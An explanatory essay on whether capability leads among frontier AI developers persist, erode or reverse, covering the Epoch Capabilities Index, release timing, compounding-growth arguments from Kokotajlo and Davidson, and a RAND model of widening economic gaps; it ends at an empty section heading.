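# Whether leads between frontier AI developers persist, erode or reverse

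## What it means for an AI developer to lead

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. As of December 2026, the clearest examples are Anthropic and OpenAI, both in San Francisco. Google is their nearest American challenger. Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, are further behind. One company is usually slightly ahead, and some people expect such a lead to grow until nobody can close it. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on what "ahead" means, because people use the word for several quantities that do not always change together.

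These models are large language models, programs that read and write text and code and can carry out long tasks on a computer. In pretraining, a developer trains a model on a huge body of text until it predicts well what comes next. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In alignment, the developer then tries to make the model do what its users and developer intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model of that name, credits years of research in all three areas.

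Developers decide separately whether to release a model, and they often release it in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations. It planned to open the model over the following days to paying ChatGPT users, and also through cloud services and an API, which lets other companies' software call the model. Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company put Claude Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans in November 2026 and kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, for vetted groups. Developers can also withdraw a model after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, suspended access to it for a time and then restored it. Public rankings therefore compare the models that companies have chosen to release, and most of these companies also have unreleased models.

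### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ranking developers requires measuring their models, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored from 0 to 100%. Once the best models all score near 100% on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which is more capable. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

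The method resembles the scoring of an IQ test. Each model has one unknown number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *s* that describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A logistic (S-shaped) curve links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a much stronger model should score close to 100%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. If most models fail a benchmark and a few succeed, the fit assigns it a high difficulty and treats success on it as evidence of high capability. Because different models have taken many of the same tests, the fit can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same scale even if no single benchmark is informative about both.

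The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The zero point has no meaning, so it makes no sense to call a model at 174 "3% better" than one at 169. Differences can be compared, though, because a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures how long a software task a model can complete, based on the time a human expert needs for it.

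These scores are uncertain. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and it estimates the error by refitting the index 500 times on resampled data. For the best models of mid-2026, the 90% intervals extend about three points either way. These intervals don't cover every source of error. Developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and some scores come from the developers' own reports, though Epoch AI also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

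Scores also change after publication, because each new batch of results changes the joint fit. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's figure for the same model was 169. Many rivals are separated by no more than three points, so comparisons between two models are only safe when both scores come from the same version of the index.

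The index also shows how fast the frontier as a whole is moving. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI drew a straight line through the models that had the highest score on the day they came out. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the line has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier, non-reasoning models. At the current rate, an error of three points corresponds to about two and a half months of progress, which is larger than many of the leads that people argue about.

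### Four things people call a lead

The simplest kind of lead is the *level gap*, which is the difference or ratio between leader and follower at one moment, on a stated measure. A *time lead* is how long the follower takes to reach the leader's current level. Analysts can't observe a time lead until the follower reaches that level, so they estimate it by dividing the level gap by the follower's expected rate of improvement. A five-point gap is a time lead of a little over four months if the follower improves by 14 points a year, or ten months at the older pace of 6 points a year.

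A lead measured in points can grow while the lead measured in time stays the same. Suppose a follower reaches each score exactly four months after the leader. While the frontier rises by 6 points a year, the follower is 2 points behind. If the pace of both then rises to 14 points a year, the gap grows to 4.7 points, although the follower is still four months behind.

A *rate advantage* is a faster pace of improvement than a rival's, and a company can have one while it is well behind. Finally, people call a company the leader because it has an advantage in resources or sales, such as more money, customers or compute (the computing power for running experiments, training models and serving users). Such advantages may help a developer improve faster later, but they are not capability. For example, suspending Fable 5 left Anthropic with less to sell but did not set back its research.

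A developer can start a period ahead in level and still improve more slowly, on average, than a rival. In early August 2025, OpenAI was clearly ahead of Anthropic. Its GPT-5 stood at 150.0 on Epoch AI's figures, and Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at 144.4. By 9 June 2026, Anthropic had released Fable 5, at 162.5, and OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. Anthropic had gained 18 points in ten months and OpenAI just under 12.

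That rate advantage is less reliable than it sounds, because a rate calculated from a handful of releases depends heavily on the first and last of them. The gap was down to about one point in early February 2026, but in late April, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, it was 5.8 points, slightly wider than in August. From August to late April, then, the two companies' rates were practically equal. Anthropic's whole advantage over the ten months came from its releases in the last few weeks.

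The same episode tests the estimate of time leads. OpenAI's 5.6-point gap in August 2025, at 14 points a year, implied a time lead of almost five months. Anthropic matched GPT-5's score after about three and a half months, with Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. It still trailed the leader, because Google had raised the frontier to 153 with Gemini 3 Pro six days earlier.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

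The most recent example began on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that the model had scored a record 174 on the index, against 169 for the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point gap is a time lead of about four months. Yet on 17 November Epoch AI reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the two models at the top of the index. Measured by released models, OpenAI caught up in at most eight days.

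Both statements are true. The frontier takes roughly four months to gain five points, but that does not predict when OpenAI's next model will appear, because OpenAI did not start working on those five points on 9 November. GPT-6 Astra was already several weeks old by then, and its score reflected what OpenAI could do when it built that model. The company had been working on a successor in the meantime, and had presumably made most of the four months' progress by the time Fable 5.2 came out.

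Release timing alone can make one developer appear to lead another. Suppose two developers always have the same underlying capability, and both improve by 14 points a year. Each releases a model every four months, and their schedules are two months apart. Every new model then beats the rival's current one by 2.3 points, so first place changes hands every two months and each release sets a record, even though neither developer is ever ahead in its laboratory. If one of them delays a release, the other's apparent lead grows by more than a point for each month of delay.

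Release timing probably does not explain all five points in November. GPT-6 Astra would have had to be more than four months old on 9 November to account for them all. Epoch AI's data of 1 September do not include it, so it was probably no more than about ten weeks old, and ten weeks of progress at the usual pace comes to 2.7 points. The other two points or so might be a real advance by Anthropic that OpenAI happened to match at once, or they might be noise, since they are well within the usual error.

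The frontier may also have been advancing faster than 14 points a year by November. Extending Epoch AI's line to 12 November gives an expected frontier score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, as is GPT-6.2 Astra, which is roughly tied with it. If the frontier has sped up, five points represent less than four months of progress. But the line comes from the September version of the index, and GPT-6 Astra's score was later revised from 166 to 169, which suggests that a shift in the scale could explain part of the excess over the expected score.

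### First place and the leading group

A lead *persists* if the gap holds or grows, *erodes* if the gap shrinks, and *reverses* if the follower passes the leader. The measure needs to be stated, because rankings differ between measures. When GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall, with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Lee found that it scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but trailed on software engineering, 164 to 167. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the same two models tied on a set of tasks from Epoch AI's own day-to-day work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Each met 65% of the standards that human staff would have to meet.

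After the November releases, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found OpenAI ahead on a hard new benchmark of 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. If every task counts equally, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is about six tasks. Safety filters, which block requests on dangerous subjects, lower both leading models' scores in cybersecurity and biology. Kan and colleagues suspect that Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology because its rivals refuse more often. Whether a refusal should count against a model depends on whether one is measuring its ability or its usefulness to a customer.

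With this much noise, identifying the leading group is often more informative than identifying the single leader. The table shows each developer's best score in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, before the autumn releases, and its distance from the top score, converted into time at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | ECI (90% interval) | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
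| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 7.3 | 6.3 |
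| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The intervals for Anthropic and OpenAI almost coincide, so we cannot tell from these data which was ahead. The gap between these two and the other developers is much easier to defend, though the order among the others is again mostly guesswork. The size of the leading group depends on the cut-off chosen. In September it had two members with a cut-off of three months and six with a cut-off of six months.

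Whether a lead counts as lasting depends on whether leading means holding first place or belonging to the leading group. Between June and November 2026, first place on the index went from Anthropic to OpenAI and back, and then to a near tie. That amounts to several reversals in first place in five months, but none in the leading group under the narrower cut-off, because both companies stayed in the top two throughout.

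## The argument that small advantages in speed compound

In autumn 2026 the gap between the two best models was worth a few months of progress at most. Some people expect even a gap that small to decide the contest, because they think AI progress compounds: each gain raises the size of the next one. If one developer compounds slightly faster than another, the ratio between their capabilities grows for as long as the difference in pace continues. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

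1. Developers differ in pace.
2. The difference lasts, so the same developer stays the faster one.
3. Being ahead does not slow the leader relative to its followers.
4. The race runs long enough for the difference to add up.
5. A large ratio between leader and follower gives the leader real power.

If one developer stays faster, is not disadvantaged by being ahead and has enough time, simple arithmetic means the ratio will eventually exceed any given number. The claim about power is separate, and it is why the ratio matters to people outside the industry.

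### Steady growth

Suppose two developers start level, and one grows by 110% a year and the other by 100%. The leader multiplies its level by 2.1 each year and the follower by 2, so the ratio between them rises by 5% a year (2.1/2 = 1.05). In general:

ratio after t years = starting ratio × ((1 + leader's growth) / (1 + follower's growth))^t

If the ratio of leader to follower grows 5% a year, it takes about 14 years to double. By then the follower, which doubles every year, has grown almost 19,000-fold and is only one year behind. With a larger edge, such as annual growth of 150% against 100%, the ratio doubles in about three years.

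The result depends heavily on the same developer staying faster. If a coin toss decided each year which of the two had the 5% edge, the typical gap after 14 years would be about 20%, and either might be ahead.

Ratios between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also aren't meaningful, because the index's zero is arbitrary. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay published by the research organisation Forethought, uses chess to illustrate the problem. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But the scale is logarithmic, so gaining a fixed number of points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, and its improvement could equally be called exponential. The compounding argument is easiest to assess for quantities with a real zero, such as economic output or the number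 of ideas a project can use.

### From Bostrom to Kokotajlo

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In the scenario that people associate with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one project gains this advantage alone and quickly, through an intelligence explosion in which AI systems design better AI systems. A small lead matters in that scenario because the leader starts the explosion first.

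Many people came to find this unrealistic. They expected continuous progress, spread over many projects, with trade and theft carrying inventions between them. They often cited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who thought the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument and tried to show that one project might still end up dominant. (A soft takeoff is a gradual acceleration, as opposed to a sudden jump.)

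Kokotajlo started from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of about 1910. That example is questionable, since the economy of 1910 could hardly have supplied a 1939 army with fuel. But if a 30-year lead was enough for world domination in the industrial era, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in a future that moves 10 to 100 times as fast. Technology projects quite often have leads of that length.

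Kokotajlo used a simple model to show that a project can get far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. In the model, each project either publishes or hoards its innovations, and it can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use the most innovations, even if the rest of the world together invents far more. If having more innovations to use also speeds up a project's pace, the largest hoard grows fastest and the gap widens.

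Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. He also thought wealthy backers could fund a secretive project for about five years, as DeepMind's parent company was then covering losses of about a billion dollars a year. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more.

In Kokotajlo's closing scenario, a one-year lead narrows to six months, which he mistakenly equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times that speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, so the lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

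Kokotajlo found a more serious error himself and withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds 10 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead, but if the rival speeds up to 100 a year, the leader is less than four months ahead.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp. The distance between the cars grows, but a car that entered three seconds before the other is still three seconds ahead on the motorway. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year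 lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. He still thought that a corporation starting with 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

A commenter on the review asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that it might. The answer matters because acceleration affects the two leads very differently. Both probably matter, because the lead in ideas determines what a leader can do to its rival today and the lead in time determines how long it has to do it.

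### Accelerating growth

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers two economies that grow at the same steady rate. If one is eight times the size of the other, it stays eight times the size. Davidson expects the larger economy to pull further ahead once AI and robots can do most work. A country could then turn its output into more AI labour, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

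He describes each country's output Y with the curve

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. On this curve the growth rate at any moment is kY, so the larger economy always grows faster. A difference in level is enough to create a difference in pace, and the difference in pace then lasts for as long as the curve does. This is a much stronger form of compounding than the steady kind. The table shows what happens with k = 0.1, a leader that starts at 1 and a follower that starts at 0.9.

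| Time (periods) | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Time lead (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.74 | 2.1 | 1.11 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 8.26 | 12 | 1.11 |

The follower moves along the same curve as the leader, always 1.11 periods behind. (The starting ratio of their levels is also 1.11, but only because of the numbers chosen.) The ratio grows even though the lag is constant, because it equals the factor by which the follower will grow over the next 1.11 periods, and that factor keeps rising. So a constant lead in time can mean a growing gap in level once growth accelerates. For example, a four-month lead puts the leader at 1.26 times the follower's level if the follower doubles every year, and at 16 times if it doubles every month.

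*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, illustrates the same effect with two cyclists riding 30 seconds apart. The distance between them is constant on the flat but grows on a downhill stretch, even though they are still 30 seconds apart. The paper applies this to poor countries that adopt AI later than rich ones. In its central scenario, a ten-year delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what immediate adoption would have produced. If growth then settles at a high but steady rate everywhere, the gap stays the same. If growth at the frontier falls back to its old rate, the followers keep benefiting from the boost for a while and the gap closes. A fixed delay therefore widens the ratio between leader and follower only while growth is accelerating.

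In Davidson's curve, most of the widening comes very late. The ratio reaches 2 only at t = 8.9, when the leader has already grown ninefold, and reaches 12 one period later. At t = 10 the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so the largest ratios come from the least reliable part of the curve.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what growth of this kind would require. When AI improves AI, each round of improvement takes some time, which the essay calls the generation time. Capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before that date, as rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would fit into four years. In practice, generation time has a minimum, because training a model or manufacturing a better chip cannot be instant. Growth may still be faster than exponential,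 but capability never reaches infinity. The essay's argument allows for a curve like Davidson's to fit a large part of the real path. According to the essay, self-improving AI would also widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. But the essay gives no support for a 12-fold ratio calculated from the last hundredth of the curve.

### Selling, trading and the 50% threshold

These models treat each actor as largely self-sufficient, and Christiano's main reply to Kokotajlo was that successful companies don't work that way. A company lets others use its technology because they pay for it, and spends the money on developing more. A project that hoards its technology earns less, can buy less compute and falls behind the projects that sell theirs.

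Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company could support a hoarder for several years. But in a rapidly growing economy, backers who could afford the leading project one year would be poor three years later compared with the owners of the projects that sell. Kokotajlo came to accept that a hoarder's lead would shrink along with its relative funding. He thought a government might still keep a secret project ahead, because it could tax the booming economy to fund the project.

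Christiano's objection applies less to companies that sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Anthropic and OpenAI largely do this too, since customers can use their models without receiving a copy. These companies can earn money from a lead while keeping at least some of their methods secret, though rivals may still learn from the product.

Christiano's doubts were mainly about companies. In a comment that Kokotajlo's *Review* quotes, he agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war. A company starts from a much smaller base, and to own more compute than everyone else combined, it would already need to account for a large share of the world's spending.

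Trade also limits how far anyone can outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose both sides of every trade gain the same absolute amount. A company that makes up 1% of the world economy then grows 99 times as fast as the rest, in percentage terms, because its base is 99 times smaller. At 10% of the world economy it grows nine times as fast, and at 50% it grows no faster than the rest.

This limit assumes that the gains from trade are split equally, but a monopolist could demand a larger share. Davidson points out that a sole American supplier of advanced AI labour might capture most of the gains, whereas competing suppliers might lose most of them to their customers. The limit also does little to constrain how far one AI developer can outgrow another, because both are small next to the world economy, and one could become ten times the size of the other without coming near 50% of it.

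Davidson arrives at a 50% threshold in a different way. Countries that trade extensively grow as one unit, so on his curve the larger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow without trading with the others, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

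Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Its share can't rise eightfold from a quarter, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives roughly that figure.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but at very high growth rates a country might recover the loss quickly. Davidson is more convinced by the objection that the leader's knowledge would spread to others. He concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent that spread.

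The threshold is relevant to AI developers only if followers can pool their work and exclude the leader. Davidson's countries can do this by refusing to trade. In Kokotajlo's model, the leader combines everything the others publish with research it keeps to itself, so it doesn't need to be larger than the rest combined. Kokotajlo doubted that rivals could easily form a coalition to share research only with each other, and companies that publish their methods or release their models' weights make them available to the leader too. On this point, his model seems closer to the AI industry than Davidson's does.

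### What a large lead would be good for

A wide gap might still give the leader little power. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay written before GPT-5's release, compares AI to the stealth bomber. It argues that a country two years behind has slightly worse AIs, which is very different from having none. The essay's one exception is a threshold beyond which AI rapidly improves itself without limit. It argues that someone could win a race to that threshold but probably couldn't control the result.

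Whether the follower is only "slightly worse" depends on how fast its capability grows. If its capability doubles every year, a two-year lead makes the leader four times as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader almost 17 million times as capable. Neither ratio measures how much power the leader would have, which depends on what it could do with the extra capability.

Davidson's appendix on a single company is the most concrete attempt to describe how a small lead could compound. The company would first establish a monopoly on frontier AI. It might do so by being the first to automate its own research, gaining a temporary lead from the resulting burst of progress, and using that lead to buy most of the world's AI compute. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. The monopoly would give it control of practically all of the world's cognitive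 labour, adjusted for quality.

To produce most of the world's output, the company would also need physical capital, such as factories and robots. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. He generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion worth and then has nine months before a rival catches up. If its machines could build copies of themselves fast enough to double its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion worth by then.

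This result depends almost entirely on the assumption of monthly doubling. Davidson himself estimates a doubling time of about one year for the period just after AI can match people at most tasks. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. He later added that the company might start from more advanced AI, which makes faster doubling more plausible. Overall, he considers it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the world.

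The appendix offers much less support for the idea that a small lead over other AI developers grows by itself. The company gets its monopoly from a burst of progress and then protects it through compute purchases, lobbying or sabotage. Davidson also expects the monopoly to be temporary. In his calculation, the company races to turn the monopoly into physical capital before another developer automates its research and acquires a similar number of chips.

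### The premises that need evidence

If one developer stays faster than another, the ratio between them grows, but the mathematics doesn't establish that any developer does stay faster. That is hard to determine from a short record. A steady edge of 5% a year would be impossible to detect when the measured pace depends on a handful of releases, as it does for Anthropic and OpenAI. Longer records from other industries can at least show whether fast-growing companies usually stay fast.

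The assumption that being ahead does not slow the leader relative to its followers is probably the weakest of the five. Kokotajlo withdrew his argument because shared progress shrinks a lead measured in time, and Davidson is most uncertain about diffusion. Evidence on how quickly rivals copy a leader is directly relevant, as is evidence on whether a lead brings in enough money and customers to make up for the copying.

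A 5% edge takes fourteen years to double the ratio between leader and follower, which is longer than large language models have existed. Whether the race will last that long is partly a matter of forecasting. If growth accelerates, the doubling could come far sooner, so much depends on whether AI speeds up AI research and whether it does so mainly for the company that owns it.

Whether a large ratio leads to power is also an empirical question, but the available evidence comes from past industries and covers only modest kinds of power, such as a leader's ability to keep its profits and customers. No company has ever come close to a decisive strategic advantage, so for that part of the claim there are only models like Davidson's.

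## What makes a gap close, hold steady or widen

A leader can improve faster than its followers by its own efforts while the followers catch up by copying it. One equation shows how the two effects combine. Let g be the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's, so that g = 0 means they are level and g = 0.1 puts the leader about 10% ahead. Then:

change in g per year = a + b × g

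The constant a is the leader's rate advantage, the amount it gains on the follower each year regardless of the size of the gap. The coefficient b describes how the size of the gap affects its growth. It is negative if a follower has more to copy the further behind it is, and positive if being ahead makes the leader faster. If both happen, b is the net effect.

Suppose the leader's rate advantage is 0.10 a year and the follower closes the gap at a rate of 0.40 a year, so b = −0.40. While g is below 0.25, the leader gains more than the follower recovers, and the lead grows. When g reaches 0.25, the follower recovers 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 a year, which cancels the leader's advantage. The lead settles there, at about 28%, and a lead that starts larger shrinks to the same size. A company can therefore innovate faster than its rival for decades without its lead continuing to grow.

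Once the gap has settled, both companies improve at the same measured pace, because copying makes up for the follower's slower innovation. Equal growth rates therefore don't show that two companies are equally inventive. If the leader then stopped innovating faster than the follower, the gap would halve in about 21 months.

If b is zero, the ratio grows by a constant percentage each year, as in the steady-growth case. If b is positive, any lead grows as long as the follower has no rate advantage. With a = 0 and b = 0.10, a 5% lead becomes about 45% after 20 years, and after 40 years the leader's level is roughly 15 times the follower's.

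Positive feedback can also protect a leader that is otherwise slower. Suppose b is still 0.10 but the follower has a rate advantage of 0.02 a year. The two effects balance at g = 0.2, a lead of about 22%. The follower overtakes a leader with a smaller lead than that, while a leader with a larger one pulls away. Early luck could then decide the outcome, which can't happen when b is negative.

Faster progress might raise the leader's rate advantage, a, without changing the copying rate, b, if leaks and spying stayed at human speed as Kokotajlo expected. In the example with catch-up, if a rises tenfold and b stays at 0.40 a year, the gap still stops growing, but at 2.5 instead of 0.25, which puts the leader at 12 times the follower's level.

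### Three gaps that feed each other

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the same kind of equation to several gaps at once. In it, Sytsma (2026) models two economic blocs, such as rival alliances of countries. T is the gap in the quality of their AI technology, D the gap in deployment (how widely each economy uses AI), and H the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy needed to run it. All three are logarithms. In the notation used above, the equations are:

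change in T = a₁ + b₁T + β × (the smaller of D and H)

change in D = a₂ + b₂D + ρT − τ × (the excess of D over H, if any)

change in H = a₃ + b₃H + μY

As before, each gap has its own constant term and coefficient. The new terms connect the gaps. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology (β), and better technology leads to wider use (ρ). A bloc with higher income spends more on hardware (μ, where Y is the income gap). The τ term is a brake, because a bloc can't run more AI than its hardware allows. The constant terms represent a temporary head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. After that, whether the gaps close depends only on the coefficients.

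Two gaps that would each close alone can widen together if they reinforce each other strongly enough. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and only T and D matter. Suppose the technology gap alone closes at 0.3 a year and the deployment gap at 0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.2. A technology gap of 1 can then sustain a deployment gap of 0.2/0.2 = 1, which in turn can sustain a technology gap of only 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. Because this is smaller than the original technology gap, both gaps close.

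If β and ρ are both 0.3 instead, a technology gap of 1 sustains a deployment gap of 1.5, which in turn sustains a technology gap of 1.5. The loop adds more than catch-up removes, so both gaps grow. In general, if each gap would close on its own, both close only when the product of the two catch-up rates exceeds the product of the two cross-effects. The catch-up product in both examples is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is more than the first example's cross-effect product of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 but less than the second's 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

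Without cross-effects, half the technology gap would disappear in a little over two years. With cross-effects of 0.2, the gaps eventually halve only every 16 years, and with cross-effects of 0.3 they double every 13 years. The last two cases would be hard to tell apart in practice, because a few years of data would show a nearly constant lead in both.

When hardware is scarce, the feedback runs through investment. Higher income buys more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps each close at 0.2 a year, β is 0.7 and μ is 0.05. In the version of the model where investment responds quickly, the gaps widen if βμ exceeds b₁(b₃ + μ). Here βμ is 0.035 and b₁(b₃ + μ) is 0.03, so they widen. A chip shortage slows the leader's deployment but may still help it stay ahead, because the follower can't afford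 to buy as many chips.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run. The runs covered four lengths of head start and either fast or slow adjustment of ordinary capital, such as factories and machinery. The main measure was whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. The table shows the results. Its first two counts are calculated from the percentages in the report.

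| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps tend to close | 844 | 21% |
| Gaps widen, but income gap stays below hundredfold | 1,132 | 28% |
| Hundredfold gap, with a self-reinforcing technology gap | 1,942 | 49% |
| Hundredfold gap, through hardware investment | 80 | 2% |
| Hundredfold gap, through the deployment loop alone | 2 | 0.05% |

About half the runs ended in a hundredfold gap. The share ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow capital, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast capital. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gaps tended to close. In runs where the gap widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's, though in the model that lead would keep growing.

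Extreme gaps also took a long time to develop. Sytsma's shorter article of the same name, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years in runs where the technology gap reinforced itself and about 14.5 years where it did not. Some of the self-reinforcing runs took only three years.

The share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap depends heavily on the range chosen for b₁, the coefficient for how much a technology lead directly speeds up the leader's research. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. Around 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how likely extreme dominance is, but they do show that, within this model, it depends almost entirely on whether b₁ is positive.

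The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on a questionable step. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, and assumes that automated research makes the leader's progress four times as fast. After discounts for copying and for other influences on technology, the leader gains about 0.53 a year on the follower. That difference in pace belongs in the constant a₁, but Sytsma uses it as b₁, which multiplies the existing gap. The two are equivalent only when T is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. A constant advantage would widen the gap steadily, without compounding.

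The ranges for the cross-effects also make divergence more likely. Both β and ρ run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that there is no precedent for estimating them. At their average values of 0.5, their product is 0.25. The fastest catch-up rates in the ranges, 0.30 for technology and 0.36 for deployment, multiply to only 0.11. So with plentiful hardware, average cross-effects outweigh even the strongest catch-up that the simulations allow.

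Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold income gap by acting once the gap reached fivefold. A strong package of measures to restrict the leader's computing and slow its research prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without a self-reinforcing technology gap, but in only 12% of the cases with one. This difference follows partly from the test's assumptions, because the strong package lowers b₁ by only 0.06. The positive values of b₁ average 0.25, so most stay positive.

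Applying the results to AI companies is harder still. Sytsma's blocs finance their hardware from their own income, whereas a company that is behind can raise money from investors, hire the leader's staff and rent the same chips. The model also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of workers never limits what additional AI can produce. In an appendix that relaxes this assumption, a deployment gap affects income less as long as people still do much of the work, but runaway gaps remain possible.

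Finally, the model's coefficients stay fixed. Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, leads that would otherwise grow forever would usually become very large but stay finite. That seems plausible for companies, since a rival far behind has more to copy. The model's feedback loops are more useful than its simulated percentages for understanding a contest between developers.

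### Whether leaders or challengers try harder

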